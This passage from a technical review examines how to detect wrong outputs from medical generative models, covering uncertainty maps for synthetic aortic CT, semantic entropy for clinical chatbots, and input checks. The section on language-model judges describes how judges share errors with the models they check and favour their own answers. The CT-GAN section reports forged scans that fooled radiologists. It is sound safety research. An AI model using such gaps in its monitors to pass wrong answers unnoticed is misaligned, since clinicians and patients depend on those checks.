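The size of the effect is less certain, because the scans were simulated and the classifier that counted tumours was only 80% accurate. Models trained on matched pairs of scans also did better. The least biased one had no discriminator and only minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference from the real T1-weighted scan. It failed clearly only when its training data contained no tumours. An input check could have helped in that case, because the training inputs had no tumours either.

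### When the measurements fit two anatomies

Better training data cannot prevent every such error. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, study models that have to recover an image x from measurements

y = f(x) + e,

where f describes what the scanner records and e is noise. Suppose that two different anatomies, x₁ and x₂, could have produced the same measurements. A model that returns a single image x̂ must then be wrong about at least one of them:

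max(‖x̂ − x₁‖, ‖x̂ − x₂‖) ≥ ½ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If two patients have almost the same measurements but only the first has a blood clot, a model that draws the clot for both invents it for the second, and a model that leaves it out for both misses it in the first. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a model can wrongly add a detail in this way only if the detail is almost invisible in the measurements. They also give algorithms that estimate how large such errors can be for a given input, without knowing the true image.

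A clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep learning method for faster MRI, found that image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained new artifacts. Not all of these would mislead a doctor, but in two patients the artifacts resembled disease where other images from the same examinations showed no lesions.

A check on the output can still catch anatomy that no patient has. In *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration compared the outlines of breasts in synthetic and real mammograms. Their software follows the edge of the breast, records how sharply it turns, and flags unusual patterns. A nipple, for example, should produce one sharp turn, not three. The software achieved AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two collections of synthetic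 images. Three imaging scientists agreed with it on about two-thirds of the 1% of images that it ranked as most abnormal.

That is useful for cleaning a set of training images, which don't need to match any particular patient. But a synthetic scan used for diagnosis must match the patient, and it could be missing the patient's tumour even if the outline of the breast looks natural.

### Measuring wrong anatomy with an outline

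An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery. Doctors need to see the lumen, the channel blood flows through, and any clot along the wall. Blood and clot look almost the same on plain CT. An injected iodine-based contrast agent brightens the blood and leaves the clot dark, but some patients are allergic to it, and it carries risks for people with poor kidney function.

In *AortaDiff*, Ou, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce the contrast image from random noise, guided by the plain scan. A single network learns to produce the synthetic image and an outline of the lumen together. The outlines reached a Dice score of 0.89 for the lumen but only 0.53 for the clot, which is often a thin ring. In ten test cases, the lumen's diameter was off by 4.19 mm on average, compared with 5.78 mm for an nnU-Net that worked directly from the plain scan. The researchers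 named uncertainty estimation as a gap for future work.

In October 2026, some of the same researchers tested whether variation among repeated outputs reveals where the anatomy is wrong (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*). Most earlier studies had measured error by differences in brightness or in a network's features, which only indirectly reflect whether an artery has the right shape. The researchers instead compared AortaDiff's lumen outline with a reference outline drawn from the real contrast scan. They counted every pixel within the aorta on which the two disagreed as an error, and treated a slice with a low Dice score as wrong.

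This works only if the outline matches the image that comes with it. To check, the researchers ran three separately trained outlining networks on the synthetic images. The networks' outlines agreed with AortaDiff's at an average Dice score of 0.95, which the researchers take as confirmation. But AortaDiff's outlines agreed with the reference at 0.90, so the mismatch between outline and image may be as much as half the size of the error they set out to measure. Mistakes by the three networks probably explain some of this mismatch. Still, part of what counts as wrong anatomy may be a poor outline of a correct image.

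Poor alignment between a patient's two scans could also look like an error, so the researchers kept only slices where the aortas in the two scans overlapped with a Dice score above 0.90. This left 1,316 slices from 20 Oxford patients. The results hardly differed between the better-aligned slices and the rest.

Comparing lumen outlines doesn't check anything outside the lumen. A real contrast scan of the abdomen also shows the kidneys, the liver and many smaller vessels, any of which may hold an unexpected finding. A synthetic scan could show a kidney artery incorrectly and still have a Dice score of 1 if its lumen were perfect.

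### Six sources of variation

Five of the six methods produce 400 versions of each image and compute the variance at every pixel i:

uᵢ = (1/400) Σₙ (xᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ − x̄ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the pixel's brightness in version n and x̄ᵢ is its average over all versions. The methods differ in what changes from one version to the next.

Repeated sampling changes only the random noise from which the diffusion model starts. Monte Carlo dropout, which did well on the liver MRI scans at MD Anderson, also changes the network from run to run. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on after training. Here, dropout set half of the values in certain layers to zero, and the researchers ran 20 random settings with 20 samples each.

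The sixth method, BayesDiff, needs only one run. It estimates the uncertainty in the weights of the network's last layer and calculates how far that uncertainty spreads through the diffusion steps.

The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong pixels from correct ones, and the rank correlation between uncertainty and error across small regions of the aorta. The last column, on stents, comes from a second set of patients. The ranges in that column cover four ways of reducing an uncertainty map to one number, such as taking its average or maximum.

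| Method | What changes | Wrong pixels, AUROC | Wrong regions, correlation | Stents, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Parts of the network switched off | 0.830 | 0.65 | 0.77–0.83 |
| HyperDiff | Weights, which a second network generates | 0.815 | 0.64 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Repeated sampling | Starting noise | 0.809 | 0.60 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Altered inputs | Rotation, size and crop of the plain scan | 0.787 | 0.56 | 0.80–0.85 |
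| Ensemble | Four separately trained models | 0.689 | 0.44 | 0.78–0.81 |
| BayesDiff | Weights of the last layer | 0.493 | −0.24 | 0.48–0.82 |

Ou and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo dropout because it was among the best methods at every scale and requires no extra training if the model already uses dropout. The ensemble did worse at locating errors, although disagreement among five models had worked best for the liver outlines at MD Anderson. HyperDiff gave very low uncertainty to some wrong pixels. Averaging over a region largely hid this, because the neighbouring wrong pixels had high uncertainty.

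BayesDiff did no better than guessing at the pixel level, and the regions it marked as most uncertain tended to contain fewer errors. The researchers suggest that the last layer alone gives too little information about the rest of the network. But BayesDiff took only 0.22 seconds per test case, while the other methods took 42 to 55 seconds. The 0.22 seconds for one run suggests that a "test case" is a single slice. If so, Monte Carlo dropout would need about 48 minutes for the average Oxford patient's 66 slices.

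### Severe failures and small errors

A clinician deciding whether to use a synthetic image needs to know whether the slice as a whole is reliable. The researchers counted a slice as a failure if its Dice score fell below a limit, and tried a range of limits. At a limit of 0.65, which counted only severe errors as failures, four of the methods had AUROCs above 0.9. Their AUROCs stayed above 0.8 until the limit reached about 0.85, then fell further as smaller errors began to count as failures.

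The methods ranked the better images poorly. Even with HyperDiff, which ranked the slices best, discarding the 95% with the highest uncertainty raised the average Dice score only from about 0.90 to about 0.93.

Errors in this range can matter. If a lumen is 30 mm wide and the model draws it as a circle 27 mm wide with the same centre, the Dice score is

2 × 13.5² ÷ (13.5² + 15²) = 0.895,

which is about average for this model. Uncertainty would be a poor guide to whether a particular image had such an error or was almost exact. A low score is therefore a reason not to discard an image, but it doesn't justify measuring an artery on it.

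The second set of patients came from hospitals in Poland, the UK, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. It had 5,950 slices from 61 patients, and 1,575 of the slices, from 18 patients, showed stents, which were absent from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout was the most consistent method here too, with AUROCs above 0.8 at nearly every limit. These patients had no expert outlines, so the reference outlines came from an nnU-Net trained on the Oxford data, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

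Every method except BayesDiff and the one conventional detector in the comparison detected the stents with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. The conventional detector, a nearest-neighbour distance on features, scored 0.43 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The highest uncertainty was often in badly drawn anatomy near the stent rather than on the stent itself, which is arguably better for a safety check. But metal is very bright on plain CT, so a simple brightness rule, which the study did not test, might find many stents before the model generates anything.

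The large number of slices makes these results look more certain than they are. Neighbouring slices of one aorta are very similar, so the Oxford results depend on 20 patients and the stent results on 18 patients with stents. If those 18 came mainly from one or two hospitals, the detectors may also have responded to differences between scanners.

### When all the samples agree

Variation among samples can reveal only part of an error. For a pixel whose true brightness is t,

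average squared error = variance + (average output − t)².

The uncertainty map contains only the first term, the variance between samples. Computing the second term requires the true scan. Suppose a pixel shows clot, with a brightness of 0.3 in the true scan. If half of the 400 samples draw it correctly and half draw blood at 0.8, the variance is 0.0625 and the pixel stands out on the map. If all 400 draw blood at about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the variance is only 0.0004. The pixel is then wrong in every sample, but it looks more certain on the map because its variance is more than 150 times smaller.

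This could happen with the aorta. In one of the earlier AortaDiff test cases, the clot lay along the back and one side, which pushed the lumen off centre. Several competing models drew the lumen as a large circle in the middle, a more typical arrangement. If the plain scan contains too little information to place the clot, a model can draw the typical anatomy every time, and taking more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the variance.

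In a related result, Iagaru and colleagues prove that a model will wrongly transfer small details from one possible image to another if its samples all fit the measurements but vary too little compared with the range of images that fit. They warn that the samples' low variance can then make an invented feature look like a confident finding.

Variation can even fall when a model goes wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging*, studied a model that takes microscope images of untreated cells and predicts how the cells would look after a drug or a genetic change. They separated two kinds of variation:

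total variance = average variance within each version of the network + variance between the versions' average outputs

The versions came from Monte Carlo dropout. Under unfamiliar conditions the model's outputs often became more alike, so the researchers treated unusually low variance between versions as the warning sign. This rule detected badly wrong images with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.89 in four tests. Treating high variance as the warning sign would have given AUROCs of 0.11 to 0.21, far worse than guessing.

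For the stents, high variance correctly indicated a problem. Wu and colleagues advise testing again in each new setting whether high or low variance is the warning sign. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), an overview of the field, finds no single detection method that works well in all clinical settings.

### Mouse X-rays and radiation dose maps

A less demanding design compares new data with the training data and does not check the generated image. Binda, Paneta and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Generative AI Applications in Preclinical Imaging through Hybrid Anomaly Detection*, built such a check for two products of BIOEMTECH, an Athens company that makes imaging systems for laboratory animals.

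The first product turns a photograph of a mouse into a synthetic X-ray. One network finds 18 points on the animal's body and draws its pose, and another, trained on 1,428 pairs of poses and X-rays, generates the X-ray. Researchers lay it under images of where a radioactive substance has collected, to identify the parts of the body. The second product estimates a three-dimensional map of radiation dose from flat scans, which otherwise requires slow physical simulations.

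The check makes two comparisons. First, it computes simple statistics of a new image, such as its median brightness and entropy, and compares them with a Gaussian mixture (a sum of several bell-shaped clouds) fitted to the training images. It flags an image whose likelihood falls below a chosen percentile. Second, CLIP, a general image-and-caption model, converts the image into a vector x. Principal component analysis gives the closest match x̂ along the main directions of the training vectors, and the squared distance between the two is the score:

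loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The statistics should catch an image that is too dark or too noisy, and CLIP should catch a strange object, such as a plastic test model in place of a mouse. Binda and colleagues show examples of flagged images but report no sensitivity, specificity or AUROC. They also chose the number of directions so that the check flagged about the same share of test images as training images, which controls how often it flags images but not whether the flags are correct. Their claims that the check improves reliability and reduces manual oversight therefore lack published support. Several of the researchers work for the companies involved.

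The design would also miss errors on familiar inputs. The X-ray generator appears to receive only the mouse's pose, so an old fracture could not affect the image. A mouse with an ordinary pose but an unusual skeleton would pass the check, and the generator would produce an ordinary X-ray. That may not matter for a rough anatomical guide, but it rules out using the image to examine the bones.

### Looking for local departures during reconstruction

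*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares the model's predictions with the patient's own measurements. The paper tests this method on CT images that a diffusion model reconstructs from X-ray measurements at only 24 angles, far fewer than an ordinary scan uses. Many different images would fit so few measurements, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned from healthy abdomens.

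At each step of the reconstruction, two influences change the image. One, the prior, moves it towards a typical healthy scan, and the other moves it towards agreement with the measurements. If the patient's liver is healthy, the second should need to correct the first only a little. A tumour should require a larger correction in one place. KLIP adds up the squared size of the corrections in each small block B of the image, over a chosen range of steps from t₀ to t₁:

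KLIP(B) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖g(t) · s_B(x, y, t)‖² ] dt

Here s_B is the correction to that block based on the measurements y, g(t) is the amount of noise the process uses at step t, and E averages over several reconstructions. Without the limits on blocks and steps, the sum estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the measurements shift the model's distribution from what it was without them.

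A simple example replaces the image with a single number. If the model's distribution for that number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the measurement noise also has a variance of 1, the divergence is y²/8 plus a constant, where y is the measurement. A measurement of 1 adds 0.125 to the constant and a measurement of 4 adds 2, so the score rises steeply as the measurement moves away from the model's mean.

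The researchers took 100 healthy CT images and added a realistic artificial tumour to a copy of each. They chose the block size and the range of steps by adding star shapes to the same healthy images. They then tested the method on the tumours with two diffusion models, one trained on whole images and the other on patches. In the table, "whole image" means telling images with tumours from healthy ones, and "location" means finding the blocks that contain the tumour.

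| AUROC for tumours | Whole image | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image model, KLIP | 0.776 | 0.878 |
| Whole-image model, divergence without limits | 0.602 | 0.856 |
| Patch model, KLIP | 0.502 | 0.732 |
| Patch model, divergence without limits | 0.545 | 0.672 |

A safety check needs the whole-image score, but the patch model's was no better than guessing. The settings are part of the problem. Tuning them on tumours instead of stars raised the whole-image model's AUROC to 0.87 for tumours but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.68 for stars. Two established detectors, which received the full image instead of 24 sets of measurements, found the stars almost perfectly but also struggled with the tumours, scoring about 0.50.

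KLIP adds only about 2% to reconstruction time. All the evidence for it comes from simulation, and the researchers used the same formula to create the measurements and to reconstruct the images, which makes the task easier than with a real scanner. They also tested whether KLIP found tumours, not whether the model had reconstructed those areas badly, so a high score might mark a tumour that the model reconstructed correctly because the measurements constrained it.

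The opposite error, erasing a real tumour, is more dangerous. If a tumour leaves almost no trace in the 24 sets of measurements, an image without it needs almost no correction to match them, so the model can draw healthy liver in its place and still get a low KLIP score. The same limit applies to *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026), which tests each CT reconstruction against the recorded X-ray data and flags any that do not fit. The test can detect an invented feature that contradicts the measurements, but not one that is consistent with them. It would be even harder to apply to synthetic contrast CT, because no scanner has recorded where the contrast agent would have gone.

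## Clinical language models and questions outside their competence

Hospitals now use large language models to summarise patient records and answer clinicians' questions. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Like a generated scan, the text can be wrong without looking unusual. It is also hard to say what would count as an unfamiliar input for such a model.

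### What counts as unfamiliar

The developers of a liver model can compare a new scan with every scan in the training set. A hospital can't do this with a language model, because the training text is vast and developers often do not disclose it. Questions are also open-ended, and a language model can name any diagnosis, so no list of labels shows which questions are outside its competence.

The wording of a question is also a poor guide to whether a model can answer it correctly. A nurse might type "pt on warfrin, ok 2 take ibuprofen??", which looks odd, but a model will probably answer correctly because the danger of combining these drugs is well documented. The same model may give an invented dose in response to a clearly worded question about a drug approved last month. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even very large models are still limited by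 their training data and can give overconfident wrong answers on rare cases.

A check on a clinical language model could have any of three targets:

- **A request outside the intended use.** Someone asks a tool for summarising records to choose a chemotherapy dose. The answer may be right, but nobody has validated the tool for this.
- **A case for which the model lacks knowledge.** The question is within the intended use, but the training text contained too little about the disease.
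- **A fabricated answer.** The model reports a pacemaker that the patient never had. This can happen with a routine question about a common condition.

Researchers usually call fabricated answers hallucinations. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucinations into seven kinds, including invented references and distortion of the information supplied with the question.

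A language model's gaps in knowledge can be hard to foresee. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. One of the best, DeepSeek-R1-70B, answered 83% to 93% of the questions correctly in each of ten specialties but only 31% in speech and language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. No other model exceeded 35% there. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the wording of the questions, though faulty answer keys might explain part of it.

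### Predicting a thumbs-down

In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the electronic health records of an academic medical centre. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each answer. The researchers counted a thumbs-down as a rejection and tried to predict rejections before the model answered.

The system logged 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, and users rated 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and the hospital's own tests, the researchers had 878 rated questions. Users had rejected a third of the answers.

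The predictor was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The researchers considered five features: the text of the question, the user's job, the department, which of two OpenAI models would answer, and the length of the patient's record. They trained a model on each of the 31 possible combinations of features, using the first eight weeks of data, and chose the one that performed best on the next four. They tested it on the following 19 weeks, retraining it each week on the ratings received so far.

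The best combination used every input except the length of the record and had an AUROC of 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767). Without the text of the question it scored 0.715, and the text alone scored 0.618. Nearly all of the predictive power therefore came from who was asking and which model would answer. When the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to estimate the chance of acceptance, it scored about 0.52 to 0.53, close to guessing.

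Users rejected the answers to 168 of the 427 rated questions in the test weeks. The table shows four thresholds, all chosen on earlier data.

| Aim of the threshold | Questions flagged | Rejections caught, of 168 | Accepted answers flagged, of 259 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few false flags | 25 | 22 | 3 | 88% |
| Balance | 263 | 138 | 125 | 52% |
| Few misses | 346 | 158 | 188 | 46% |
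| Almost no misses | 415 | 167 | 248 | 40% |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the top row to withhold answers and the bottom rows to trigger warnings or further checks. The first use is plausible, although the top row misses 146 of the 168 rejections. The bottom row has a recall of 99%, but it flags 97% of all questions. A hospital could get nearly the same result by running the further checks on every question, and flagging every question would be right 39% of the time.

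### Why a rejection is not an error

In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another that a summary had left out a pacemaker, earlier stents and the reason for admission. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more detail, while a general summary may be enough for nurse practitioners. Users can reject a correct answer for being too vague or accept a wrong one without noticing the error, and convincing fabrications are probably the errors they are most likely to accept.

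Nobody in the study checked the answers against the patients' records, so the study's AUROC measures how well the predictor anticipates users' dissatisfaction. Patient flow coordinators rejected 69% of the answers they rated, so the predictor will tend to flag their questions whatever they ask. In a department whose staff are usually satisfied, the predictor may well not flag a question that the model cannot answer. It also scores each question before the model answers, so a correct answer and a fabricated one to the same question get the same score.

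The people who rate answers may also differ from those who don't. Residents used the system often but seldom gave feedback, while registered nurses gave it much more often than average.

The predictor could still help a hospital find where users are dissatisfied with the tool. Users rejected 46.6% of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 25.5% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. Moving everyone to GPT-4.1 mini might reduce rejections more than any flag would, unless the two models had received different kinds of questions.

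### Asking the same question ten times

A fabricated answer often changes when someone repeats the question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this observation to build a detector for what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

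Counting different wordings would exaggerate the uncertainty, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of the sampled answers that fall in each group. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that reveal nothing else.

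Suppose that a doctor asks which drug to try first, and that seven of ten answers name one drug, two name another and one names a third. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong, just as repeated synthetic contrast scans can agree on the wrong anatomy.

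Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. A classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers averaged 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different collection than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, an advantage in a hospital where the questions keep changing. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained them.

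### Semantic entropy on medical questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, put 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists to GPT-4o, ten times each. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On 105 questions whose answers specialists judged, semantic entropy reached 0.97.

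The 0.97 deserves some caution, because the software grouped the answers properly for only 30% of the questions. A preprint of the study, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), also reports conflicting accuracy figures for questions where all ten answers formed a single group. The specialists judged 90% of the answers right when the researchers picked them by group, but only 57% when they picked them by lowest perplexity. The two figures should match if all the answers in a group mean the same thing, so either some groups mixed different meanings or the ratings were inconsistent. Even at 90%, about one in ten of these unanimous answers was wrong.

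In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about single radiology images 15 times. They withheld the answer if the entropy exceeded 0.3. They used logarithms to base 10, so this threshold equals about 0.69 nats, and the example with three drugs would exceed it.

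| Model | Questions | Right before filtering | Questions still answered | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All 706 | 51.7% | 334 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | All 706 | 54.8% | 499 | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 125 on abnormalities | 13.6% | 11 | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 125 on abnormalities | 12.8% | 31 | 9.7% |

(Wienholt and colleagues give 63.8% for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but their separate results for the two image collections combine to 68.3%, which also matches the gain of 13.5 points that they report.)

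For GPT-4o, the filter withheld about 262 of 341 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 77%, and passed the other 79. It also withheld about 110 of 365 right answers. Much of the overall accuracy came from easy questions, such as whether an image was a CT or an MRI. On questions that asked what was abnormal, the filter made GPT-4.1 slightly worse. Of the 31 answers it passed as consistent, 28 were wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer errors, but a more accurate model can also be more consistent in its remaining errors.

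The threshold was also more lenient than it sounds. If the model gives one answer nine times out of 15 and the opposite answer six times, the entropy is 0.292, which is low enough to pass. Wienholt and colleagues advise calibrating the threshold for each model and use, and regard their study as a proof of concept.

Fifteen answers require 210 comparisons of meaning, which made up most of the cost of about $0.72 per question. The check took about six seconds with the steps run in parallel. Other versions need less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports matching the performance of earlier estimates with 41% fewer sampled answers on average. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal values with around a hundredth of the computation, but with some loss of accuracy.

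A hospital might not need to sample at all if the answer is a choice from a short list. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probability GPT-4o assigned to its answer predicted correctness on medical licensing exams with an AUROC of 0.87. Errors are harder to detect in free text. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* found that a perplexity score separated right from wrong generated diagnoses with an AUROC of only 0.666.

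Testoni and Calixto also found that semantic entropy was the strongest method overall, but its reliability varied with the specialty and the type of question. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model they tested, had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated.

### Keeping a specialist model to its subject

It is easier to define which requests fall outside a model's intended use when the model has a narrow purpose. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) worked with two such models, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health. On questions from other fields, EYE-LLaMA mostly invented answers, while MentaLLaMA tended to relate everything to mental health.

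Their check switches off the most active neurons in one layer, a few at a time, until the meaning of the answer changes. They expect answers to questions within the specialty to survive more of this damage. The suspicion score is 1 minus the share of the layer's neurons that had to go. The check compares the score with those of familiar questions set aside for calibration:

p = (calibration questions that score at least as high + 1) ÷ (all calibration questions + 1)

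If 5 of 199 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question, p is 6/200, or 0.03, so a limit of 0.05 would flag the new question. The full method combines the p-values of three layers. If new questions within the specialty come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, the rule flags at most 5% of them by mistake. There is no guarantee of how many unsuitable questions it catches.

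The unsuitable questions came from research papers on COVID-19 and from general medical exams. The method's AUROCs were 2% to 37% higher than those of three alternatives, but all three were simpler versions of the same method, so the comparison does not show whether it beats an ordinary classifier that sorts questions by topic. False alarms stayed within the limits for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded some of the higher limits for MentaLLaMA.

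Another possible score uses a model fine-tuned for one field, meaning trained further on text from that field. The survey of foundation models describes a likelihood ratio that compares a question's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. Odd spelling should lower both probabilities, so its effect should largely cancel out, much as the ratios for images were meant to cancel the effect of plain backgrounds.

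The task is easier still when the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested classifiers with six possible labels on plausible complaints, such as migraine, that fitted none of them. The ideal response is to spread the probability evenly across the six labels, which gives an entropy of 2.58 bits. One of the proposed methods, M-SMC, reached about 2.5 bits, while ordinary output probabilities reached only 1.0 to 2.1.

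All of these checks detect only off-topic questions, so they would miss an eye question about a disease that barely appears in EYE-LLaMA's training data, or a routine eye question to which the model gives a made-up answer.

### Checking the answer against a source

Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model documents to work from, such as guidelines or the patient's record. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists its advantages: answers draw on pre-approved sources, readers can see where a claim comes from, and the system can more safely decline when it finds no evidence. Retrieval also helps with gaps in the model's knowledge, because the documents can include new guidelines that were missing from the training text.

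Retrieval doesn't stop a model from misreading or ignoring the documents, so someone still has to compare the answer with them. This comparison could have caught false information in the cardiology summaries if the record contradicted it. It would probably have missed the omission of the pacemaker from one summary, since every sentence in that summary may have been true. A check for omissions has to start from the record and look for important facts that the answer leaves out. Comparing the answer with the documents also can't reveal that the guideline is out of date or the record is wrong.

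### A second model as judge

Clinicians have no time to compare every answer with a record, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to do it. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 66% to 96% agreement between these judges and human experts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. These figures can overstate how well a judge catches errors. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect expert 90% of the time but catches no errors. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

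Results on fabrications are weaker. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six models judged summaries of clinical data for radiologists. Their consistency with experts on hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. The judges missed some fabrications and reported others that did not exist. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models responded appropriately when a question left out necessary facts. On a sample of 50 answers, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, which is a worse error in a safety check than being too strict.

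A judge may also share the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that a model may also favour its own answers. Using a judge from another developer should reduce both problems but is unlikely to eliminate shared errors.

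Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the judge normally misses a fifth of errors. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the first model's, it passes 20 wrong answers. If the two models share the misconception behind half of the errors, the judge misses all 50 of those and 10 of the other 50, so it passes 60.

Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, on tasks that were not specifically medical. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

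10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Using stronger models does not necessarily remove the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors remained correlated between two different kinds of judge, even with each vendor's higher-tier model.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison with clinicians in which the best of five judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges improved agreement only a little. It recommends keeping physicians as the main reference and validating a judge separately on each criterion. The most important criterion for a safety check is whether the judge catches dangerous errors, and a hospital can measure that only on answers physicians have already found to be wrong.

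## Forged and synthetic scans that look normal to a check

An input check flags unfamiliar scans and accepts those that resemble genuine data. A forger who uses a generative model to alter or create a scan tries to produce an image with that resemblance. The forger also chooses what the scan will wrongly show, whereas the wrong anatomy in synthetic contrast scans was accidental.

Suppose someone removes a tumour from a CT scan. A reconstruction detector trained on scans of healthy people should give the altered scan a lower anomaly score than the original, because the altered scan is closer to the training data. If someone adds a tumour, the same detector may well flag the scan, but a doctor would probably take the flag as further evidence of cancer. A detector trained on scans of both healthy people and cancer patients would be unlikely to flag either altered scan.

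### Lung nodules added and removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how well such forgeries mislead doctors and software. They used a generative model to add lung nodules (small growths that can be cancerous) to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. Thirty scans had nodules added, 30 had nodules removed, and 20 were untouched. The researchers also ran the scans through a lung cancer screening model that had won a major competition in 2017.

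The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added nodules and judged 94% of those with removed nodules to be healthy. They made one mistake in 60 diagnoses on the untouched scans, so carelessness does not explain the result. One radiologist noticed noise in one altered scan, and nobody reported anything else unusual.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. The warning helped more with added nodules than with removed ones, but it also led to many false alarms about genuine scans. Three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, so each percentage is based on only 15 diagnoses.

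The paper also gives a second set of rates: 99.2% and 95.8% without a warning, and 70% and 90% with one. These match the first set if the software counts as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. But in the detailed results, the software still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with removed nodules, and the radiologists judged 81 of 90 such scans healthy, which is 90%, not 94%. These discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion.

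The forgeries were also small. The added nodules averaged 14.4 mm across. A sphere of that width has a volume of about 1.6 cubic centimetres, while a pair of lungs holds several litres, so adding one would barely change an anomaly score averaged over the whole scan, as with small brain lesions.

This was a demonstration on scans from a public research collection. Mirsky and colleagues list possible motives, including insurance fraud, ransom and sabotage of research, and mention many attacks on hospitals in 2018, which leaked data and interrupted services. Neither their study nor the later experiments with synthetic images establish whether anyone has used an altered scan against a real patient or insurer, and a successful forgery might never be discovered.

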